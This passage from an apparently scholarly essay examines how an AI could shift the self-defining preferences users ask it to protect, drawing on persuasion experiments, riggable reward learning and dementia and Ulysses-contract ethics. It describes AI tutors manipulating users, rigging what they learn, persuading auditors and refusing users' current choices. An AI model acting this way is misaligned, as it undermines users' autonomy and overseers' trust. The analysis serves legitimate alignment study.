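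The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the experimenters held it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised almost 15 pence more per person for charity, out of a £1 bonus, than professional fundraisers did. But about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect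 on a new donation.

A person's sense of what defines them may be harder to change than their opinions on policy or their willingness to make a small donation. But participants talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a tutor has a year with a student. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future work.

Even a temporary change of mind could let a plan past a designation. Suppose one conversation lowers the weight of Ben's taste from 0.6 to 0.4, which lets the study plan through. If 14% of the shift lasted, as in the follow-up, his weight would drift back to about 0.57 and the penalty to 0.34. By then he would have spent most of the year studying. A rule delaying changes to a designation by several months would prevent this, provided the tutor didn't try to change his mind again in the meantime.

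### Freezing a designation or having it protect itself

A stricter rule would freeze the first designation permanently. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes the same choice for AI advisors that adapt to a user's values. An advisor can "drop anchor" by holding to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by following whatever the user currently aspires to. Lang thinks either policy would fail if an advisor always followed it.

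Freezing the designation removes the incentive to change Ben's mind later, because the penalty stays at 0.36 even if the tutor talks him out of jazz. The tutor still has an incentive to influence the first designation, so someone else should record it, preferably before Ben and the tutor have met. The tutor could also change how Ben interprets the designation. If Ben agrees that having the radio on while he studies counts as keeping up his taste for jazz, the same designation protects much less.

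The rule doesn't address the authority problem. The only reason to favor Ben's first designation over his second is that it came first. He may have made it during a week of heartbreak or under the influence of a persuasive older brother, and freezing it would make that influence permanent.

A gentler idea is to include the designation itself among the features it protects. Ben would give some weight to his taste, some to his memory, and some to being a person who makes this same designation. The tutor would then incur a penalty for making it hard for him to return to his original list.

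For example, Ben might give a weight of 0.5 to the taste, 0.3 to the memory and 0.2 to the designation itself. The penalty for the study plan is now 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, so the tutor still rejects it. But suppose the tutor could talk Ben out of the designation, lowering its reachability from 0.9 to 0.2. Under the weights in force when the tutor starts talking, the penalty for this is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. Afterwards the study plan incurs no penalty, so the whole scheme scores 0.25 − 0.14, or 0.11, and the tutor goes ahead. To prevent this, Ben would have to give the designation a weight of about 0.36. He would also need to give the taste about 0.42 to block the study plan, which leaves less than a quarter of the total weight for everything else.

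A large enough weight on the designation itself would deter interference, but it would protect a manipulated designation just as firmly. Suppose the tutor reached Ben first, and he now gives 0.6 to the memory and 0.4 to the designation itself. Another AI, bound by the same designation, could explain to him how the tutor had steered him. People can't forget at will that someone has fooled them, so the explanation might lower the reachability of his current list from 0.9 to 0.1. The penalty would be 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.32, and the second AI would stay silent unless it valued telling him more than that. An honest correction is often harder to reverse than the deception it corrects, so a penalty on irreversible change can protect the deception.

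### Learning rules that an AI can't rig

Another approach is to design the rule by which an AI learns the weights so that the AI can't gain by interfering. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Its example is a child who will take up whatever career a parent advises. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1. If the child knows that his mother would say banker and his father would say doctor, he can decide his career himself by choosing whom to ask, while appearing to learn what he should do.

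They call a learning rule riggable if the AI's actions can shift what it should expect to learn. Carried over to designations, an unriggable rule is one for which, from any point onward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w_i]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[w_i]\quad\text{for every feature } i \text{ and all policies } \pi,\pi'$$

The expected weight of each feature must be the same whatever the AI does. Ben's tutor breaks this condition, because the expected weight of his taste is 0.6 if the tutor keeps quiet and 0 if it persuades him.

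Riggable rules can lead to clearly wasteful behaviour. In one variant of the career example, asking the mother takes an extra point off the child's score, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because he would score 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor, even though asking his father would have been better by the standards of either career.

An unriggable rule can still give an AI a reason to interfere. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for a white win is one half either way, so the rule is unriggable. The program will still swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is easy.

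The same trick could work on Ben. Suppose he will find out tomorrow whether his course is on weekday evenings, which would threaten his music, or on Sundays, which would threaten his religious commitment. The two schedules are equally likely, and he plans to designate whichever commitment the course threatens. Tonight the tutor persuades him to designate the other one instead, by arguing that the threatened one can't be saved. He is still equally likely to designate either, but his designation will now protect only the commitment that wasn't threatened.

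The stronger condition rules this out. A learning rule is uninfluenceable if what the AI learns depends only on facts about the world that it can discover but not affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. If the AI must pursue the goal somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence that goal. A frozen designation works the same way. If the AI must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. But if it must pursue what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by changing what's inside.

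For designations, the last version has the AI use the weights Ben would have chosen on the baseline, where he never spoke to the tutor. These weights could be more up to date than a frozen list, because they would reflect changes Ben would have gone through anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual rule of this kind in a small grid world, where an agent could ask either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each move reduced its score by 0.1. When both parents would have said doctor, an ordinary learner avoided asking, which left the question undecided, and went straight for the money. Its expected score was 4.9, but by the parents' standard it scored −0.1. The counterfactual agent, which used what the mother would have said under a fixed default plan, went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were random and independent, the ordinary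 learner asked the father because he was nearer. It averaged 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0.

The first result matters most for designations, because a tutor that gave music a low weight until told otherwise would have the same reason never to ask Ben about it. The comparison of scores is less telling, because the experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. They showed that an agent can stop avoiding the question, but someone still had to decide whose answer counted.

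Another drawback of the baseline designation is that nobody can observe it for a real person. A company could compare Ben with similar students who don't use the tutor, but this would give an average, and a designation is supposed to capture how he differs from it. The company would also have to decide whether Ben would have used a rival tutor if he didn't have this one. If the tutor makes the estimate, its errors may favour its own plans, and no one can check the estimate against the facts.

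The baseline Ben also has no obvious authority over the actual one. The baseline Ben's preferences have causes too, such as his friends and the advertisements he sees. In Ruth's case, an AI following the rule would obey the Ruth who never read the arguments about God over the Ruth who asked for them and spent a year thinking about them.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. A designation that Ben can revise whenever he likes is such a process, so a company that gives him that freedom can't also promise that the tutor has no way to exploit it.

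### Short questions and ordered preferences

Armstrong starts his 2019 agenda for combining a person's preferences from the danger that a question can create a preference that wasn't there before, and that a longer exchange gives the questioner more scope to create one. His remedy is the one-step hypothetical, a brief question about an imagined situation that doesn't take the person far from their ordinary state of mind. "Would you mind if you never enjoyed jazz again?" would qualify, but a long story about a musician who gave up the piano and became a surgeon would not, even if it ended with the same question.

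Armstrong also saw that a person's own meta-preferences could permit manipulation again. A person may hold the meta-preference "if a long argument convinces me, I want to believe it", and an AI that honoured this could argue at any length. Armstrong would accept conditional preferences only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate anyone, could meet the condition.

The persuasion experiments offer some support for keeping the questioning short, since the AI's advantage disappeared when it had less room for claims. But over conversations of around six turns, the restricted AI still moved people about as far as the coached debaters did. A single question would presumably persuade less, though the experiments didn't test one. The restriction also applies only while the AI is asking, and it doesn't remove the incentive to influence the answer. A tutor could spend all week discussing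 Ben's future and then ask him one short, neutral question on Friday.

Armstrong answers the regress by ordering preferences by level and letting each meta-preference refer only to preferences below it. This excludes loops such as "simple preferences should count for more", which is itself simple and would increase its own weight. It would also exclude a designation that assigns weight to itself. Because there is a highest level, the calculation always ends.

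There are no preferences above the highest meta-preferences, so the AI combines them by a default method that the designers supply. Armstrong regarded the result as something the AI constructs, not a set of true preferences it discovers, and he admitted that the method rests on some arbitrary choices. His default also avoids the simplest form of Friedman's objection, because a strong attachment can survive a weak meta-preference against it. But the housewife in Friedman's example may strongly approve of her role, and no way of arranging preferences into levels can establish whether that approval should be strong.

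Armstrong expected that if an AI announces "this is what you really prefer", many people will say no simply because a machine has told them. He suggested involving people in the construction. He even suggested that if the result seemed safe enough, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Such manipulation would make Ben's agreement worthless as evidence that the AI had identified his preferences correctly.

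### An outside vetter

A company could appoint a person, an institution or a separate AI to examine changes to a designation before they take effect, instead of relying on a formula. Lang describes how such vetting might work, although in his proposal the advisor does it in conversation with the user.

Lang's advisor keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become. If a user rejects the second model, Lang sees three possible explanations: the model was wrong, the user's values have changed, or the user is disowning an ideal because it is hard to live up to. A lapsed vegetarian who now says that she never cared about animals might fit any of them. Lang suggests noting whether she says she "never" held the value or "no longer" holds it, and asking for her reasons. He would require more justification for a change that is abrupt, important and poorly explained.

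This would probably catch Ben's change, since the weight of his taste fell from 0.6 to 0 after one conversation. His case also calls for a fourth explanation, that somebody with an interest in the outcome persuaded him. Ben could give good reasons for the change because the tutor supplied them. A vetter would therefore need to see the tutor's side of the conversation and check its claims, which the people in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't do themselves.

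Requiring more justification for abrupt changes would miss what happened to Clare, because her AI changed her over a year through small differences in tone, and no single step would look abrupt. It would help to compare each new designation with one from a year or two earlier, and to test whether the AI's tone varied with her remarks about religion.

The vetter has to be independent because a tutor that vetted Ben's changes would have a stake in the outcome. Independence removes that conflict of interest only if the tutor can't influence the vetter. Hackenburg and colleagues include people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned AI might try to persuade.

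Lang also considers whether users could personalize the vetting method, as they personalize everything else, but concludes that this would be self-defeating. If the method is open to revision, the vetter must judge proposed revisions by its current method, and it may approve a revision that removes its own authority to approve revisions.

Suppose Ben's vetter accepts any change for which he can give a sensible reason. He proposes a new rule, to accept whatever changes the tutor recommends, because the tutor knows more than he does about planning a career. That is a sensible reason, so the vetter approves the new rule under the old one. From then on the vetter checks nothing, and the tutor can rewrite the designation at will.

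Lang infers that an advisor can't be neutral about how values change. Someone has to decide in advance how the method treats those changes, and Ben can't be given full control of that decision. The vetter can stop the tutor from exploiting him, but only by letting whoever wrote the vetter's rules decide who has authority.

### Which problem each proposal solves

| Proposal | Incentive to shift the designation | Authority of the designation |
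|---|---|---|
| Freeze the first designation | Solved once the designation exists | Not solved: the earliest list wins by rule |
| Let the designation protect itself | Reduced if it gets enough weight | Made worse if the list is already manipulated |
| Use the baseline designation | Solved if the estimate is accurate | Not solved: the baseline person's preferences have causes too |
| Ask only one-step hypotheticals | Not solved: only the methods of questioning are limited | Not solved |
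| Put meta-preferences in order | Not solved | The regress ends, at a default the designers chose |
| Use an uninfluenceable learning rule | Solved, if people can't revise the rule as it runs | Not solved: someone chooses which facts count |
| Appoint an outside vetter | Solved if the AI can't influence the vetter | Passed to whoever fixes the vetter's method |

Under all of these proposals, each preference still has to be validated by something other than itself. The two that end the regress, ordered meta-preferences and a vetter with a fixed method, do so by relying on a decision that someone other than Ben has made.

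The incentive problem is easier to solve, and solving it would make the regress less pressing. People accept many choices without tracing their authority all the way back. A court will normally uphold a will without asking how the person who made it came to care about the beneficiaries, but it may set the will aside if the main beneficiary put improper pressure on that person. A designation could be treated the same way, as valid by default but open to challenge if the AI that benefits from it helped shape it. In practice, someone independent would record Ben's designation before he met the tutor, and the tutor would use those weights until a vetter had approved any change and a waiting period had passed. During that period, the tutor would have to avoid discussing what Ben ought to protect. That rule would be hard to enforce because the tutor talks to him every day about his future.

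## Whether an earlier choice should bind a person who has changed

Suppose an AI has not manipulated anyone. At 22, Nora was a pacifist and gave pacifism 0.6 of the weight in her designation. At 30, after years of reading and arguing with friends, she thinks some wars are justified. She wants to become an army officer and asks an AI to coach her for the selection tests, which she would fail without help.

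The AI estimates that an army career would lower the reachability of her pacifism from 0.8 to 0.1. The plan is worth 0.25 and β is 1. Under the designation she made at 22, the penalty is 0.42, which exceeds the plan's value, so the AI refuses to coach her. If she made a new designation today, at 30, she would give pacifism no weight and the AI would agree. Freezing her first designation would have protected her from an AI that tried to change it, but here it would only make her earlier choice override her current one.

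### A person with several reward functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* offers a formal version of this problem. AI researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function that scores each step. The 2024 paper replaces this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

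$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

*S* is the set of states of the outside world, and *A* is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, where a state θ includes anything that affects how they would judge an outcome, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores each step as the person would in state θ. *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their current states and the AI's action. The AI can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. This description doesn't settle which version of the person's judgement counts, because every version has a score for every step.

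One of the paper's examples is Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When she is energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired. Over three evenings, starting tired, the totals are:

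| Who scores the evenings | AI never nudges | AI nudges every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | 30 | −300 |
| Diana when energised | −300 | 300 |
| Diana as she is when each evening starts | 30 | 100 |

The last row favours nudging, but this assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Diana, which philosophers dispute. Each version would also have a reason to exaggerate if she could choose her own numbers. Designations limit the exaggeration because the weights have to add up to 1.

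The paper compares eight rules for what an AI should aim at when people change. It calls them notions of alignment.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Does the AI nudge tired Diana? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Yes | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Yes | Earlier objections count for nothing |
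| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | No | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | No | It gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | No | It may leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | No | The AI ignores later effects |
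| Privileged reward | One version, chosen by someone | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | No | It often permits nothing |

Initial reward corresponds to keeping the designation Nora made at 22, and real-time reward corresponds to following her latest one. Natural shifts reward resembles using the designation she would have made if she had never interacted with the AI.

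Keeping to a person's first preferences can also turn out badly by their later standards. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step at −10.

ParetoUD tries to avoid choosing between versions. It first requires a plan to be unambiguously desirable, which means that every version of the person must rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

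$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here π is the AI's plan and π<sub>0</sub> is inaction. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

The rule allows too few plans. Each nudge lowers tired Diana's total by 110, from 10 to −100, and raises energised Diana's by 200. The rule never adds the two together, so the gain doesn't offset the loss, and even a single nudge fails. That leaves only inaction, which always passes because no version of a person can rate it below itself. Each further version can rule out more plans but never bring one back.

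In four of the paper's five worked examples, ParetoUD recommends inaction or the system's default behaviour. The exception is Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. If an AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. Every version of Charlie accepts this, but the paper marks the result as hard to assess.

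The same rule would stop the AI from coaching Nora, because her 22-year-old self would object. If she revised her designation every decade, she would have five or six earlier selves by old age, and any one of them could block a plan.

The paper gives exactly the same scores to Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. He doesn't want this beforehand but would be glad of it afterwards. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula could distinguish between them from the scores alone. The cases differ in the kind of change each person undergoes, and philosophers have looked for an answer there.

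### The nobleman, Margo and the vampire

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him and tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

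If the middle-aged nobleman does ask, his wife may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. An AI holding Nora's first designation would be in much the same position.

But the argument also works against the young man. If his middle-aged self is effectively someone else, then he has arranged to give away someone else's land. Similarly, a greater change in Nora makes it easier to say that her earlier self never gave up her claim, but it also makes it harder to explain why that self should control another woman's career.

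Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of earlier wishes in cases of dementia. *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who enjoyed music, painting and peanut-butter sandwiches. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious disease she developed once she had dementia.

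Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but Dworkin thinks she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. So he concludes that her earlier view keeps its authority, and that doctors should respect her refusal even though she is happy now. He calls this precedent autonomy.

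Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't plan their lives as coherent wholes, and that healthy people know little about what living with dementia would be like. Some might have changed their minds if they had known how much they would still enjoy. She also argued that a policy of letting the woman with dementia die for the sake of her earlier convictions would neglect the interests she has now.

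In 1999, Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin's account of what patients lose. In her view, people can value something without being able to survey their whole lives, as long as they hold convictions about what is good and would think it a mistake to lose them. Many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's can still do this, so their present values deserve respect even where they conflict with an earlier document.

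Nora's present values have authority by both Jaworska's standard and Dworkin's. She can still survey her life, and has concluded that she was wrong about war. Dworkin's argument for obeying an earlier choice applies to someone who can no longer make that kind of choice, so it doesn't support letting her 22-year-old self decide.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a doubt about the earlier choice itself. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Paul's imaginary example is becoming a vampire, and her main real one is having a first child. Vampires may all say they love their new lives, but a woman deciding whether to become one can't know what it is like, and afterward she would judge it by a vampire's preferences. So she can't work out beforehand which life would be better for her. Paul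 suggests that she can still choose rationally, based on whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

A childless man who designates his devotion to his work is therefore guessing how much he will want it back after becoming a father. When he makes a later designation as a father, he will know what fatherhood is like, but his standards will also have changed. Paul's argument weakens the case for treating either designation as binding, and gives him a reason to expect to revise his list.

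### Self-binding directives

Some mental health laws provide for something close to the nobleman's promise. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well instructs clinicians to overrule any refusal of treatment the person makes during a later crisis. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person signs it with a member of the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for.

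People usually want a self-binding directive because help otherwise comes too late. The law sets a high bar for compulsory treatment, generally a serious risk of harm to health. Matthé Scholten, a researcher quoted by Ruhr University Bochum (2023), points out that people often suffer social and financial damage before they reach that point, for example by spending large sums during a manic episode.

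The Netherlands has had a legal scheme for self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. They reported that directives gave people more control and allowed clinicians to act before the ordinary legal threshold was met. Some thought directives reduced compulsion, because people who were reminded of what they had wanted were persuaded to accept care voluntarily. The risks they named included instructions that clinicians couldn't carry out and directives that nobody reviewed or updated.

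The researchers recruited these users through their clinicians, so people who resented their directives may have been less likely to take part. Few people in the Netherlands have a directive, and getting legal permission to act on one is slow and complicated.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed a much larger group. In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed an online survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The response rate was 5.61%, counting carers as well as patients. The researchers analysed answers from 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. The survey included a question about whether it was a good idea for a person's care plan to be respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness.

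Of the 932, 719 (77%) thought it was, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) thought it wasn't. The researchers then examined the reasons that 565 of them gave in their own words.

| | In favour (463) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts their thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Their thinking when unwell is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Concerns about drafting or using the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
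| It threatens rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters often described becoming a different person during an episode. One, who already had such an arrangement, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Opponents argued that even a bad decision made in a crisis is still the person's own. Others feared that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the document, and four people worried about pressure from relatives, clinicians or others.

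The sample was mostly white British, female and well educated, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. The question also began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have raised support. But about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law, so many of them knew what they were agreeing to.

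Their main reason doesn't apply to Nora. When illness prevented them from deciding, they wanted clinicians to obey the person they had been before the episode and would be again afterwards. Most seemed to assume that the directive would take effect only after they lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Nora has that capacity, and she will not return to her earlier self and be grateful that the AI refused.

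Some proposed Ulysses contracts would bind people who can still decide for themselves. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes them for these patients, who would probably still be legally competent when clinicians enforced the contracts. In the Netherlands, clinicians can treat someone who refused treatment in an advance directive if the person meets the legal criteria for compulsory care, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.

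There is little evidence about the results of self-binding directives. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments in 50 articles. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*, the researchers still wanted pilot projects with safeguards such as capacity assessments and independent review.

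A newer study at the same university concerns advance choice documents, which record a person's wishes about treatment but need not bind them. Tundra Space's *Advance Choice Document Implementation* cites earlier evidence that such documents cut compulsory admissions by 25%. Veeva's *Advance Choice Document Implementation* lists a planned enrolment of 374 people in a single group, so the new study has no comparison group without the documents. No controlled trial of self-binding directives themselves appears to have been published.

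### The Anchoring Problem

Someone who can still decide may also disown a value for bad reasons. In Lang's account, advisors must choose between a user's original values and the user's current ones, which he calls the Anchoring Problem. When a user disowns an ideal, the advisor has to consider that its model of the user may be mistaken, that the user's values may really have changed, or that the user may be disowning the ideal because it is hard to live up to.

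Lang treats this as akrasia, or weakness of will. He follows the philosopher Agnes Callard in describing it as a conflict between a dominant outlook, which the person endorses on reflection, and a subordinate one that still moves them. An aspiring vegetarian may sincerely think her pleasure in eating meat is irrelevant and still eat it. Lang would have the advisor support the dominant outlook by default but let the user challenge it, because the subordinate one is sometimes better. Huckleberry Finn, for example, lies to protect Jim, who is escaping slavery, even though he believes he is doing wrong.

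Lang's answer is co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user examine an apparent change together and each owes the other reasons. The advisor can compare patterns of behaviour over time, and the user knows things about their own life that the advisor doesn't. Nora wouldn't have to prove that some wars are just, only that she really has come to think so. If she feels guilty when she sees her old protest banners, that is some evidence that she is giving in to convenience. If they seem to belong to somebody else, her values have more likely changed, though neither sign is conclusive.

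Nora's change took years and she can explain it, so she should easily pass Lang's test, which is strictest for abrupt and poorly explained changes. Someone who had a sudden religious conversion would find it harder to pass, although the conversion may be just as sincere and Lang counts transformative experiences as a good reason for a radical change.

Lang says the advisor should neither veto the user's choices nor coerce the user. It may refuse to revise its model until the user gives adequate reasons, and it should wait for more evidence when the evidence is unclear. If the AI only gives advice, its refusal does little to restrict Nora, since she can ignore the advice and apply to the army anyway. But with a reachability penalty, an AI that refuses to revise the designation also keeps refusing to coach her. She would then fail the tests, so the refusal would work as a veto. To keep Lang's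 principle, the AI would have to accept her new designation after a limited period, even if it remained unconvinced.

### Keeping a feature reachable instead of fixed

A reachability penalty is less demanding of the later person than the nobleman was, since he wanted his older self to give away the land. Nora's first designation only counts against plans that would make it harder for her to return to pacifism. It doesn't require her to remain a pacifist or even act like one.

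That leaves room for compromise. Suppose the AI could instead coach Nora for the army reserve, with a short contract that left her time to see her old friends. This plan is worth 0.20 and would lower the reachability of her pacifism only to 0.5. The loss is 0.3, so the penalty under her old designation is 0.18, which is less than the plan's value, and the plan goes ahead. Her younger self might dislike it, but she could still return to pacifism. Her present self would prefer the full career, so the compromise gives her less than she wants.

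How much it helps depends on whether the measure of reachability includes how likely Nora is to try to return to pacifism. If it does, penalizing the AI when she loses interest would give it a reason to keep her wanting to be a pacifist, which is close to keeping the feature fixed.

If Margo's illness has put her former outlook out of reach whatever an AI does, its reachability is 0 both on the baseline and after any plan. The penalty is then also 0, so doctors can't use it to decide whether to follow her earlier refusal. For the new father, protecting his former outlook might mean preserving a route to caring less about his child, which he may now find horrifying.

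The conflict is sharpest when someone later wants to make it harder to return to a feature they chose to keep reachable. At 19, Grace gave 0.8 of her designation to her devotion to a small religious group. At 27, she has left the group and thinks its leader exploited her. She asks an AI to help her move away and cut off everyone who might draw her back in a weak moment. If this lowers the reachability of her devotion from 0.7 to 0.1, the penalty is 0.48, even though she now sees the option her younger self wanted to preserve as a danger.

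### Expiry dates, waiting periods and staged revision

For people who can still make their own decisions, the later designation has the stronger claim to be followed. The arguments for following the earlier one mostly depend on the person having lost that ability, and the person who has changed will have to live with the result. But a new designation may reflect a passing mood, and a plan carried out during that mood may be impossible to reverse. Rules about timing can reduce this risk without making the earlier designation permanently binding.

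An expiry date makes a designation lapse unless the person renews it. A waiting period delays any change until the person has consistently wanted it for some time. Staged revision lets the weights change in steps, with the person confirming each step.

Suppose Nora asks to move the whole 0.6 from her pacifism to features that her plans don't affect. Besides the army career, she is considering a job with an arms manufacturer. The job is also worth 0.25 but would lower the reachability of her pacifism by only 0.5. Omar has the same designation, request and plans, but his doubts about pacifism last only four months. The table gives the earliest point at which the AI would help.

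| Rule | Nora's arms job | Nora's army career | What happens to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes take effect at once | At once | At once | Either plan can go ahead |
| Six-month waiting period | After 6 months | After 6 months | Neither plan goes ahead |
| The weight falls by 0.2 every 3 months | After 3 months | After 6 months | The arms job can go ahead |
| Ten-year expiry, with no earlier changes | After 2 years | After 2 years | Neither, unless the expiry falls during his doubts |

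Under staged revision, the weight of pacifism is 0.4 after three months. The penalty is then 0.20 for the arms job, which can go ahead, and 0.28 for the army career, which can't. Staged revision therefore allows larger losses only after a longer-lasting change of mind. The drawback is that Omar can lose a good deal before he recovers his old view.

A waiting period protects him better, but it delays minor revisions as long as major ones. It can also make someone miss an opportunity. If the army accepts applications only this spring, a six-month wait would take the choice away from Nora.

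An expiry date is poor protection against a passing mood, since it may fall in the middle of one. It is useful against neglect, which worried both the British survey respondents and the Dutch interviewees. Reminding people to review their designation every few years would help, and they could still revise it in between. If someone missed the reminder, the old designation should probably stay in force with a lower weight, because letting it lapse entirely would leave people unprotected when they were too ill or busy to answer.

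Someone could combine these rules by adding features immediately, waiting six months before removing any, and reviewing the whole list every five years. Because the weights add up to 1, adding a feature reduces the protection of the others. A cautious system would therefore apply the old weights alongside the new ones during the six-month wait, even though this raises the total penalty.

Grace would do badly under any rule that delays removal, because she is most likely to go back in the months just after she leaves. An independent reviewer could waive the wait for her. But the reviewer would have to decide whether she was fleeing an abusive group or abandoning a demanding faith in a moment of anger, and people in those two situations might make identical requests.

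## Whether people can name what defines them

Waiting periods and reviews only help if the designation was roughly right when the person made it. An adult who has to say which features of her mind define her could go wrong in four ways: she may not know, she may know but lack the words, she may make up an answer without realizing it, or she may sincerely give one answer today and a different one next month.

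A better questionnaire might help someone who lacks the words to describe what defines them, and asking twice would expose an answer that changes. Neither would help much when someone confidently gives the same wrong answer both times.

### Explaining one's own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a plausible theory rather than by observing their own minds.

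Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may only have set the order in which shoppers looked at the stockings. If shoppers went from left to right and kept the latest pair that seemed no worse, they were right to say that they hadn't chosen by position. Even someone who is wrong about why she bought some stockings can be right that she is a Catholic. A designation doesn't require her to explain her choices, but it does require weights, which depend on how much each feature matters when it conflicts with something else.

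Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested something close to this. They analysed the choices of 404 people who decided, over three to five sessions, which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each patient was described by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People who finished all five sessions then scored how much each fact had influenced them. The researchers compared these scores with the influence a statistical model inferred from the choices.

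The gap was largest among people who gave the most consistent answers. They relied on very few of the facts but said that more had mattered. The difference between groups was borderline significant and disappeared when the researchers compared rankings instead of scores. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who answer consistently know how they reach their answers.

### What people would think to list

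Ana and Ben both chose a childhood memory, and neither listed kindness or honesty. In 2014 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published five experiments on which mental changes make someone seem like a different person. Changes to moral traits mattered most, ahead of lost memories and altered tastes. If Ana shares this view, she left out the feature whose loss she thinks would change her most.

But whether someone is still the same person is a different question from what she would want to be able to get back. A man may think he would be the same person without the memory of his mother's voice and still want very much to keep it. The finding is a good reason to ask people about their moral traits after they have written their own lists, but not to add those traits to everyone's list.

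People may also misjudge how long their list will suit them. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people reported more change in their personality, values and tastes over the past ten years than they expected over the next ten. At 22, Nora would probably have predicted that her pacifism would change little.

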